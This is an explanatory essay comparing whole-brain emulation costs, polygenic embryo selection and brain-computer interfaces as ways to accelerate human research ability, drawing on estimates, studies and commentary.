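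The obvious way to discover the rules for how synapses change would be to watch the same ones in a living brain for several days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Each brain therefore provides only one snapshot, so most modellers leave the strengths of connections fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form a lasting memory or acquire a skill.

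A frozen emulation might still be somewhat useful. Today's AI agents also have fixed weights, and they compensate by keeping long records they can reread. An emulated scientist could keep notes too, as people with severe amnesia do, but people can hold very little in mind at once and would struggle to master a new field this way. The summary of minimal emulation requirements on the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website does not mention learning. Schons includes it in his list of essential parts, and no existing model has everything on that list.

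djbinder suggests discovering the rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, then preserving them and examining their chemistry. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, however much money is available. The results would mostly carry over from one brain to another, since people's brains differ more in their connections than in the rules. But if the rules were slightly wrong, an emulation might start out behaving normally and gradually become disturbed, and its makers might not notice for months.

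### Eon's simulated fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Points of light beside the fly represent activity in its brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the work much more modestly, as a combination of models that other scientists had already published.

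The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates its taste neurons and calculates how the activity spreads. It then reads the output of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. The chosen neurons determine whether the fly moves forward, turns, grooms or feeds, and separate programs trained to imitate real flies control its legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

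Neuroscientists objected that the brain model contributed much less to the fly's behaviour than the video implied. The programs that moved the body could already produce walking, so almost any signal that switched them on at the right moment would have produced lifelike behaviour. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward could have produced a similar video. The model also left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated movement. Critics asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the pattern of brain activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

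Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. His critics answered that the earlier brain model would then already be a partial upload, and "upload" would no longer mean much. Eon Systems acknowledges that its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that the visual activity in the video was largely "decorative", and that learning and hormonal changes are mostly missing.

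Scrambling the connections and checking whether the fly still behaved normally could show how much the connectome contributed, but Eon's account describes no such test. The brain model that Eon borrowed, which a team led by Philip Shiu published in 2024, provides better evidence. Its predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments on real flies reasonably well, although most of the virtual brain was silent at the time. Shiu also worked on Eon's fly and co-wrote the 2025 report, and he declared on the report's website that he owns shares in Eon.

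### What one emulation would cost

djbinder attempts to price a human emulation from the scan to the electricity-hungry business of running it. The memo draws heavily on the 2025 report, and Anthropic's Claude helped with the calculations and wrote most of the appendices. The results are rough estimates, but the reasoning is explicit enough to show what they depend on.

Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy would currently take about 900,000 microscope-years. A faster type of light microscope could reduce this to 16,000, at a cost of about $4 billion, but its images are not yet sharp enough, so this estimate assumes that someone can combine its speed with the resolution of another instrument.

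To estimate the computing power needed to run an emulation, djbinder starts with a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five electrical compartments. The computer updates 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times per second of brain activity. A straightforward implementation would need about 200,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for the arithmetic and far more to move the data around. But neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so most synapses are idle at any moment. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives reduces the total arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50.

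Memory then becomes the main constraint. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, even the inactive ones, and an H100 chip holds only 80 gigabytes. The memo's three cases differ mainly in how many weak synapses the software can delete without spoiling the emulation, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and the prices are based on an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

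| Case | Weak synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | Some | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but this adds less support than an independent estimate would, because both estimates rely on the same research.

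An emulation's speed is limited because the computer must finish each step before starting the next. At normal human speed, it has 100 microseconds for each step. In the central case, calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the computer has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times, it has 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. djbinder therefore puts the maximum at about five times human speed. At that speed, an hour of running time costs $40,000 and produces five hours of thought. Each hour of thought then costs $8,000, or 40 times what a professional on $200 an hour would charge. At normal speed, it would cost 200 times as much as the professional.

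At these prices, improving emulations by trial and error would be very expensive. Running one altered copy for a year of its own experience, to check that it stayed sane and productive, would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million. A thousand such trials would cost $70 billion.

### Which assumptions matter most

Using simpler neurons would barely reduce the number of chips, because the synapses would still fill the memory, but it would make the emulation faster. A neuron with no internal compartments needs roughly a hundredth of the arithmetic, which would cut those 11 microseconds to about 0.1 microseconds. Communication between chips would then limit the speed. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop could not determine whether such simple neurons can support human thought.

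The number of chips depends more on how much memory each one has. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer Nvidia chip with 288 gigabytes, and about 7,000 of those could be enough for the central case. They also cost more to rent, so the hourly price would fall by less than the number of chips.

Compression could change the estimate far more than either. Engineers might train a small neural network to imitate the emulation, as AI companies already train small models on the output of large ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that a computer might match the brain's abilities with about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. An H100 can reach roughly that speed on the arithmetic neural networks use. If a compressed emulation could run on a handful of chips, it would cost a few dollars an hour instead of $40,000.

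djbinder thinks that compression could probably capture how a person would respond over the next few seconds, but is much less confident about how their beliefs and memories would develop over months. The small network might need to learn from an emulation that had lived through those months, which would be slow and expensive to produce. Carlsmith's figure also concerns what it takes to perform the brain's tasks, and a network could perform them well without resembling any particular person.

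Hanson's ems run two hundred times faster than djbinder's and are cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. Much of the difference arises because djbinder is pricing the first emulations, on chips like today's, while Hanson describes an economy that has had time to develop specialised hardware. If the price of chips and memory halved every two years, djbinder's emulations would cost no more than a $200-an-hour professional in about 11 to 15 years, even without compression.

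Hanson's typical speed, a thousand times human speed, would be harder to reach. The computer would have a tenth of a microsecond for each step, but a signal takes about a microsecond to travel from one chip to another and back. Engineers would need either a model with longer steps or a machine that packs the whole brain much more tightly than a data centre does. Hanson expects such hardware to be possible because neurons all work at the same time, so a machine could give each one its own small circuit.

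Even cheap emulations would have to compete with other software. Hanson assumes they arrive before AI built from scratch can do most human jobs. djbinder expects the opposite order, and thinks purpose-built AI will remain cheaper because the brain did not evolve to do research efficiently and much of it serves other purposes. Very capable AI could trace neurons and plan experiments, but the work would still have to wait for cells to mature and tissue to absorb chemicals. djbinder estimates that, with such AI, finding the rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing them on a mouse another 2 to 4, and scanning a person 2 to 4 more.

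## The case for biological enhancement

An emulated brain can't do useful research until somebody works out how synapses change during learning. A living brain already learns, so people could try to improve one. If they succeeded, some of the enhanced people might find better ways to make people smarter.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, defend a cautious version of this idea. They count human ability as a major input to scientific progress and consider what would happen if parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) chose embryos by predicted intelligence. They expect the effects over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic, although large gains could build up over several generations. Sperm and eggs grown from stem cells might make the gains much larger.

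Even a small rise in average IQ would increase the number of exceptional people. If everyone's IQ went up by 5 points, nearly three times as many people would score above 145. If only one child in ten gained those 5 points, the number would rise by less than a fifth.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in an essay on LessWrong, hopes for far stronger enhancement that would produce many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, so probably nobody ever has. He wants such people mainly to help humanity survive advanced AI. He says he made up the numbers in his table comparing possible methods, but he is confident that changing genomes before birth will work.

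His main reason is that geneticists can copy what nature has already done. They can compare the genomes and test results of a great many people to see which variants correlate with higher ability, without knowing what most of those variants do.

### Algernon's law

If smarter brains are possible and useful, it is odd that evolution hasn't already produced them. Yudkowsky based a principle on this puzzle and named it after the mouse in *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically boosted intelligence fades. *What is Algernon's Law?* gives his wording: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple change made brains better without any drawback, some of our ancestors would have acquired it by mutation and left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it. Any simple change that people still lack therefore probably has a drawback, or evolution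 had no way of producing it.

The law has several exceptions. JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, takes three from Bostrom and Sandberg. First, the trade-offs have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which was a serious burden for people who often went hungry but hardly matters to people with plenty of food. Second, evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what people value. A mutation that produced brilliant mathematicians with little interest in having children would die out, even if the mathematicians valued it. Third, evolution can't make some changes because it proceeds by small steps, and each step has to survive selection on its own.

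JanBrauner also cites iodine and coffee as simple enhancements that work, but neither is a strong counterexample. Severe iodine deficiency costs a child about 12.5 IQ points on average, according to *SRG 4*, but iodine only repairs a shortage, so its success doesn't show that anyone can improve a well-nourished brain. Coffee mostly makes people more alert, which is a minor enhancement. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) accept that attempts to improve complex evolved systems that people understand poorly often fail or backfire.

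The law applies least to genetic selection, which combines thousands of existing variants instead of making one simple change. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* gives a rough estimate of 10,000 variants that affect intelligence, most of them very slightly. About 100 more favourable variants than average would raise IQ by 15 points. On those figures, Benson-Tilsen's seven standard deviations would take about 700, so most people carry far more unfavourable variants than would need replacing. Evolution acts only weakly on a variant worth a fraction of an IQ point, which may be why so many unfavourable ones remain.

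These variants might still have hidden drawbacks. A race car is fast because its builders gave up comfort and durability, and a brain built for intelligence might require similar sacrifices. Slate Star Codex's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) finds this argument convincing in theory but wrong in practice. For example, people with an IQ of 115 are 20 per cent more likely to reach the age of 76 than people with an IQ of 100. Some of that gap may exist because people with higher IQs earn more and take better care of themselves. The comparison also covers people within the normal range, and drawbacks could appear above it. Farmers have bred chickens that grow several times faster than their ancestors, and many of these birds have weak legs and hearts.

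### The arithmetic of ten embryos

A cycle of IVF usually produces several embryos. Before one is implanted, a laboratory can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Parents who cared only about intelligence would choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain over a random choice is the expected maximum of *n* draws, in standard deviations, multiplied by the spread of predicted scores among siblings. As a formula, it is

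E(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves that share because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between children of the same parents. With ten embryos, E(*n*) is about 1.54. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variation therefore gives 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points. One that explains a third gives about 9.

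Shulman and Bostrom's table of gains uses a spread of 7.5 points. The other columns below apply the same formula to weaker scores.

| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom | Score explaining a third | Score explaining 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 9.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 15.4 points | 8.4 points |
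| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 19.8 points | 10.9 points |

A blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), calls the assumed spread conservative because siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. But siblings' IQs also differ because of chance events and testing errors, which no genetic score can predict. For predicted IQs to vary by 7.5 points, a genetic score would have to explain half of all the variation in IQ. Twin studies attribute about that much to genes, so the table shows roughly what a perfect score could achieve. Today's scores explain perhaps 8 to 16 per cent of the variation.

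Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain from selection. Going from 10 embryos to 100 takes ten times as much laboratory work and adds about 3 IQ points, if the polygenic score used to choose among them explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ.

The formula also assumes that every embryo could become a child. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that a typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos, and that the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos would have gained about 3 points. When Branwen included the actual losses in two groups of IVF patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other. The formula further assumes that genetic effects are additive and that parents select only for intelligence.

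### Why scores predict less well within families

Researchers usually build polygenic scores by studying unrelated people, whose genes are often correlated with their circumstances. Parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide more books and better schools. People tend to marry others with similar abilities, and groups with different ancestry often live in different conditions. These patterns help a score predict which of two strangers will do better on a test, but they are less help in comparing embryos from the same couple, which would grow up in the same home.

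*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* (2025) measures how much accuracy polygenic scores lose when they are used to compare siblings. The researchers tested whether the twin with the higher score also had the higher ability in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales. In young adults, the association between score and general intelligence was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 within twin pairs. The drop for height was much smaller, from 0.61 to 0.53. For parents choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, an association of 0.30 would imply a gain of nearly 5 IQ points, and an association of 0.15 would imply about 2.5.

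Researchers who sell a polygenic score got a much better result. They tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, using a 13-question reasoning test. The score's association with test results was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 between siblings. A test that short measures ability imprecisely, and correcting for this raised the researchers' estimate for siblings to 0.46. Choosing among ten embryos would then raise IQ by about 7 points, or nearly 6 without the correction.

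They also kept part of their method secret, and one of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless they disclosed it. However, they built a second score from public data and again found little loss of accuracy between siblings. The twin result for adults is imprecise, since the true association could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.23. The two groups used different scores and tests and studied people of different ages, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. A range of 2 to 7 points for the gain from selecting among ten healthy embryos covers both results.

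The commercial score was also about a third weaker in African American children than in European American ones, and weaker still in East Asian Americans, because its makers had trained it on people of European ancestry.

A more direct test would be to select embryos and see how the children turn out, but this would take decades. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed 10,000 British children and found that these polygenic scores explained 12 per cent of the variation in ability by early adulthood but very little in infancy. A clinic that tested its first children as toddlers would therefore learn almost nothing about whether selection had worked.

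Large families provide a quicker way to check predictions from DNA. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers used DNA to predict the tallest child in each of 28 families. They were right in seven families, but in five they picked a child who was shorter than the family's average. The families had about ten children each, so random guesses would have been right about three times. The prediction was useful on average but often wrong for a particular family.

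### What parents can buy

Companies already sell this kind of selection. *How to Make Superbabies* describes Heliospect as the first to offer it specifically for enhancement, and puts the expected gain at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. For a score that explains 10 per cent of the variation, the formula gives a similar range, from about 4 points with five embryos to 6 with twenty. Both figures ignore embryos that fail to implant, and they would be too high if the twin result is right. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents who also consider disease risk give up some of the gain in intelligence.

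Some medical researchers think clinics have started too early. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined scores for breast cancer risk, advises against routinely choosing embryos by such scores alone. Nobody has fully tested the scores in embryos or established their long-term effects on children's health. Supporters can reply that the parents have to choose an embryo anyway, and that a weak prediction is better than none. That reply is fairly strong for a couple already having IVF, but much weaker for a couple who would go through IVF only to gain a few IQ points.

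The ethical objections would remain even if polygenic scores predicted traits very well. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) warns that parents may form false expectations, treat children as products and stigmatise people who lack the preferred traits. Ishii wants governments and professional bodies to consider banning the practice, perhaps allowing it later for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

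The usual argument on the other side is "procreative beneficence", the view that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that some patients doubted whether they could tell which embryo was best, and wondered how they would feel if that embryo didn't lead to a pregnancy. Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Great minds think different*, would generally leave the decision to informed parents. They accept that choosing psychological traits is harder to justify than choosing a blood type, because a trait that suits one child may be bad for society if every family chooses it. Where a law is necessary to prevent serious harm, they prefer simple rules for everyone to having officials judge individual families.

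One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay feared that only a small part of the world's population would get access to enhancement, which would widen the gap between rich and poor. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a baby can't consent, and replies that the same methods could make the child unusually healthy and sane. That would reduce the risk to the child, but the child still wouldn't have consented.

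Public opinion may change quickly. In surveys, between 13 and 28 per cent of people have approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Attitudes to IVF were similarly unfavourable before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but improved greatly afterwards. Branwen still doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use embryo selection, because IVF is so unpleasant.

### Several generations in a laboratory

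Ordinary embryo selection works only with the variants that two parents happen to carry, and the next round has to wait for their children to have children. Iterated embryo selection would fit several generations into the time before one birth. MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's article by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates the idea to 2009. It has four steps:

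1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which Shulman and Bostrom assume would take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant the final embryos.

Ten six-month rounds would take five years. If every round added the 11.5 points in Shulman and Bostrom's table, the total would be 115 points, but the real gain would be smaller. As favourable variants became common, the embryos would become more alike, leaving less difference to select for. Most scores also rely on genetic markers that lie near the important variants, and the reshuffling of DNA in each generation separates some markers from those variants.

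Inbreeding would be another problem, so the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful variants. The children would be less closely related to the couple raising them, which Shulman and Bostrom think might deter parents. But the laboratory could spread the cost of creating one improved set of embryos over many families.

Benson-Tilsen thinks several methods would work, including selecting among cells as they go through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes to make sperm or eggs. He estimates very roughly that this could raise the polygenic score by ten standard deviations in a few months, for about $100,000. Since he takes the correlation between score and intelligence to be at least a third, intelligence would rise by more than three standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. If scores are only half as accurate within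 families, as the twin data suggest, the gain would be nearer 25 points.

Large-scale and iterated embryo selection both require biologists to make human sperm or eggs in the laboratory. *In Vitro Gamete Production in Mammals* divides attempts to do this into two broad kinds. The first starts with cells that are already developing into sperm or eggs, such as immature eggs in ovarian tissue, and could give prospective parents hundreds of embryos to choose from. The second starts with stem cells and is harder. Iterated selection depends on the second kind because it has to make sperm and eggs from an embryo's own stem cells.

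Biologists have made eggs from mouse stem cells and bred healthy offspring from them. Human cells have proved more difficult. *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions* (2025) reports starting meiosis in human stem cells, which is still far from producing a usable egg. Chang, Trimp and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstitution of the cellular niche requirements for primordial germ cell-like cell progression*, studied the support that the precursors of human eggs and sperm need from surrounding cells at an even earlier stage.

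Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is getting the chemical marks on DNA that switch genes on and off right. Sperm and eggs carry particular patterns of these marks, and an embryo with an excellent genome but the wrong marks may not develop into a healthy child. Nobody fully understands which patterns are safe. Several years ago, Branwen expected iterated selection to take more than ten years and thought it might not be feasible for decades.

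Cloning an exceptionally able person would avoid the inaccurate scores and the repeated rounds. Branwen puts the immediate gain at three or four standard deviations, but a clone can't be expected to exceed the donor, so repeating the process would add nothing. Editing embryos has no such ceiling in principle, but it requires knowing which variants cause a difference rather than just sit near one that does. Current methods also can't safely make more than a few edits at once.

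### Changing adults and growing neurons

If gene editing could raise adults' intelligence, they could use the gain at once. Doctors already use gene editing to treat sickle-cell disease, but they edit blood stem cells outside the body and then return them. Editing an adult brain would mean reaching billions of neurons inside the skull without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes also act while the brain is growing, so changing them later would achieve much less. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations in intelligence, but nobody has yet shown any gain from this method.

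Another proposal is to grow 100 million or more neurons in a laboratory and transplant them into the brain. Researchers have tried smaller transplants to repair brain damage. A commenter on the essay who had spent several years researching human enhancement thought the new cells would be very hard to connect properly. After an injury, people sometimes grow new connections that make matters worse.

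Neurons can also do simple tasks without a body. In 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. The electrodes sent the cells signals indicating the ball's position in a simplified game of Pong, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed. Within minutes the rallies became somewhat longer. This is evidence that cultured neurons can adapt to feedback, although the game was very easy and the cells still missed often.

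Benson-Tilsen suggests connecting a person's brain to a larger mass of cultured neural tissue, whose size the skull would not limit. This would require far better implants than exist now, and biologists would have to grow tissue that is useful to a human thinker. Cultured neurons also lack the main advantages of software. They run at ordinary biological speed, and nobody can copy what the neurons in one dish have learned into another.

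### Waiting for the children to grow up

Faster laboratory work would hardly shorten each round of enhancement. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If iterated selection took five years and growing up took 25, each round would last 30 years. Cutting selection to six months would reduce that to 25.5 years.

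At that pace, about four rounds of ordinary embryo selection fit into a century. At 5 points each, they would add 20 points, and only for families that used selection every time. One successful round of iterated selection could add more than that. A biological loop is therefore most likely to work if each cycle brings a very large gain, which might make up for the long generation time.

Ordinary scientists would keep improving the scores and the laboratory methods while the children grew up. That work would improve the next round of selection, but it wouldn't be recursive, because it wouldn't depend on anyone having become smarter. Recursive growth would begin only when enhanced adults joined the research.

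In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay, one participant argued that a gain of two standard deviations in intelligence would be enough to start an intelligence explosion among humans, because many more people would then be able to work on further enhancement. The reply was that even an adult who became that much smarter overnight might need about ten years to master a new field. The wait would be longer for a child, since an embryo selected in December 2026 would be born in 2027 and could finish a doctorate in the early 2050s.

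## The case for joining brains to computers

An embryo selected today will take decades to become a researcher, but surgeons could put an implant into an existing researcher. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Some people hope these devices will eventually join a brain to an AI so closely that the two think as one system.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes joining brains to computers as extending the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles language and planning. Our ancestors grew more intelligent as their neocortex expanded, and he expects people to add more layers that run on computers outside the skull. He predicts in his books that humans and machines will merge by 2045, according to R&D World, and he told The Guardian that intelligence would "expand a millionfold" by then.

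Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, is more worried about being left behind. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that a faster connection would let them be "symbiotic with AI". Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay called "The Merge" that merging with machines was people's best chance of surviving superintelligence. The alternative he described, as quoted in The Nation (2026), was for humanity to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.)

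Altman later co-founded Merge Labs. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect AI to become so capable that people will want to augment their brains, or feel compelled to. OpenAI invested in the company and, in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), calls brain-computer interfaces a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

An implant might restore a lost ability or give a healthy person faster access to machines, but neither would start recursive growth unless the implant also made the person and the machine together better at improving themselves. Musk and Altman mostly argue that people need to keep up with AI, which is a reason to want the technology but doesn't show that it would cause this growth.

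Sumner Norman, another founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum". Both may well use the same electrodes and software, but a device that lets a paralysed man type as fast as an able-bodied person would give the able-bodied person no advantage.

### How implants read and write

Most implants sit in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Their electrodes detect the pulses of nearby neurons. When a paralysed person tries to move a finger, neurons there still fire, and software learns which pattern of firing goes with which finger.

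Speech implants read signals from the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink trained its system for Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, and finally only imagined saying them. The software learned to turn his brain signals into speech sounds and then into words, which a computer spoke in a synthetic version of his voice.

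Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and a rival made by Paradromics has 1,600, according to Quartz's *Brain chips are getting smarter*, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A small sample can still be useful because many neurons do overlapping work. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) compares a brain region to a choir of a thousand, where hearing ten singers is enough to recognise the music. Sampling a few neurons helps with a simple message, such as which way to move a cursor, but it is less clear that it would help with a half-formed idea about chip design.

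An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. According to the Stanford review, the most mature device that both reads and writes is the artificial retina, which converts video into pulses for the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Scientists understand the retina better than any other neural circuit, yet Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that everyone fitted with earlier implants of this kind was still legally blind. For learning and memory, scientists don't fully understand even the inputs.

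Electrodes pick up the clearest signals right beside neurons, but pushing them into the brain damages tissue, and the resulting scars weaken the signal over time. The electrodes can also move, as happened when some of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled back out of his brain. The company changed its methods and reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 patients, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Other companies avoid penetrating the brain. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on its surface, and Synchron threads electrodes through blood vessels without opening the skull.

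Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain and distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across. In human cortex, a cube that wide holds roughly 16 neurons. The company therefore also wants to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect. This would presumably require gene therapy, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, another founder, expects the work to take many years.

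Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that brains have no standard format for storing ideas, so each develops its own. Better hardware would not change this. Engineers know roughly which part of anyone's motor cortex controls finger movements, but they have no such map for a person's understanding of economics. Even for finger movements, the decoding software has to learn each user's signals and readjust to them every day.

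### What patients can do now

The strongest result for speech comes from one man with ALS, who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years without needing a researcher present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent right. In everyday use, he judged 92 per cent of his sentences to be at least mostly correct. He could also use the implant to control a cursor.

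Earlier speech implants were faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute, although the faster of the two systems could recognise only 1,024 words. The newer implant has a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so most of the recent progress has been in accuracy and everyday reliability.

The best published result for typing comes from the BrainGate2 trial, in which two paralysed people used a standard keyboard layout by trying to move their fingers. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* explains that the system recognises three movements for each of ten fingers, which gives 30 characters. A language model then corrects likely mistakes. One participant reached 110 characters a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, and the other reached 47.

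Neuralink reports higher speeds but has published less about them. Some of its participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) puts the speed of Neuralink's prototype speech system at 75 words a minute.

The table converts these speeds into bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister estimate that English text carries about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At five characters a word, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

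| Method | People | Words per minute | Bits per second | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate2 typing | 2 | 22 and 9 | 1.8 and 0.8 | 1.6% for the faster user |
| Neuralink typing | Not stated | Up to 40 | 3.3 | Not stated |
| Speech implant used at home | 1 | 56 | 4.7 | Under 1% in tests |
| Neuralink speech | Not stated | 75 | 6.3 | Not stated |
| Ordinary smartphone typing | – | 36 | 3 | – |
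| Advanced typist | – | 120 | 10 | – |
| Ordinary conversation | – | 160 | 13 | – |

These implants can therefore match or beat a healthy person typing on a phone, but not one who is talking. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have tried to make conversation more natural by turning brain signals directly into sound, with a delay of only 10 milliseconds. In an open transcription test, however, listeners got 43.75 per cent of the words wrong.

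Implants do better at controlling a cursor. Neuralink says that a healthy person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits a second, that several of its participants have reached this range, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. The scores depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only about 5 bits a second for an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit for Brainfingers, a device that requires no surgery.

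The case for using implants to restore lost abilities is already strong, even though few people have taken part in trials. None of the results shows that an implant gives a healthy person faster access to a computer than speech does.

### Ten bits per second

On 30 October 2026, Musk predicted that output from Neuralink's implants would far exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years. Zheng and Meister doubt that a brain has that much information to send.

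One way to measure a person's information output is to estimate how many different actions they could choose between in a second, counting only differences that affect the result. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts but the force of the keypress doesn't. On this measure, an advanced typist produces about 10 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister used blindfolded Rubik's cube solving to test whether the typist's mind works much faster than their fingers. A competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Identifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits. In a record solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Turning the cube took slightly longer. If the hands were the main constraint, studying the cube should have been far quicker than turning it.

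Other activities give rates from about 5 bits a second, for memorising binary digits, to between 28 and 45 for reading, so ten is only a rough figure. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, and almost none of that information affects what a person does. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which feels like having all of them at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead.

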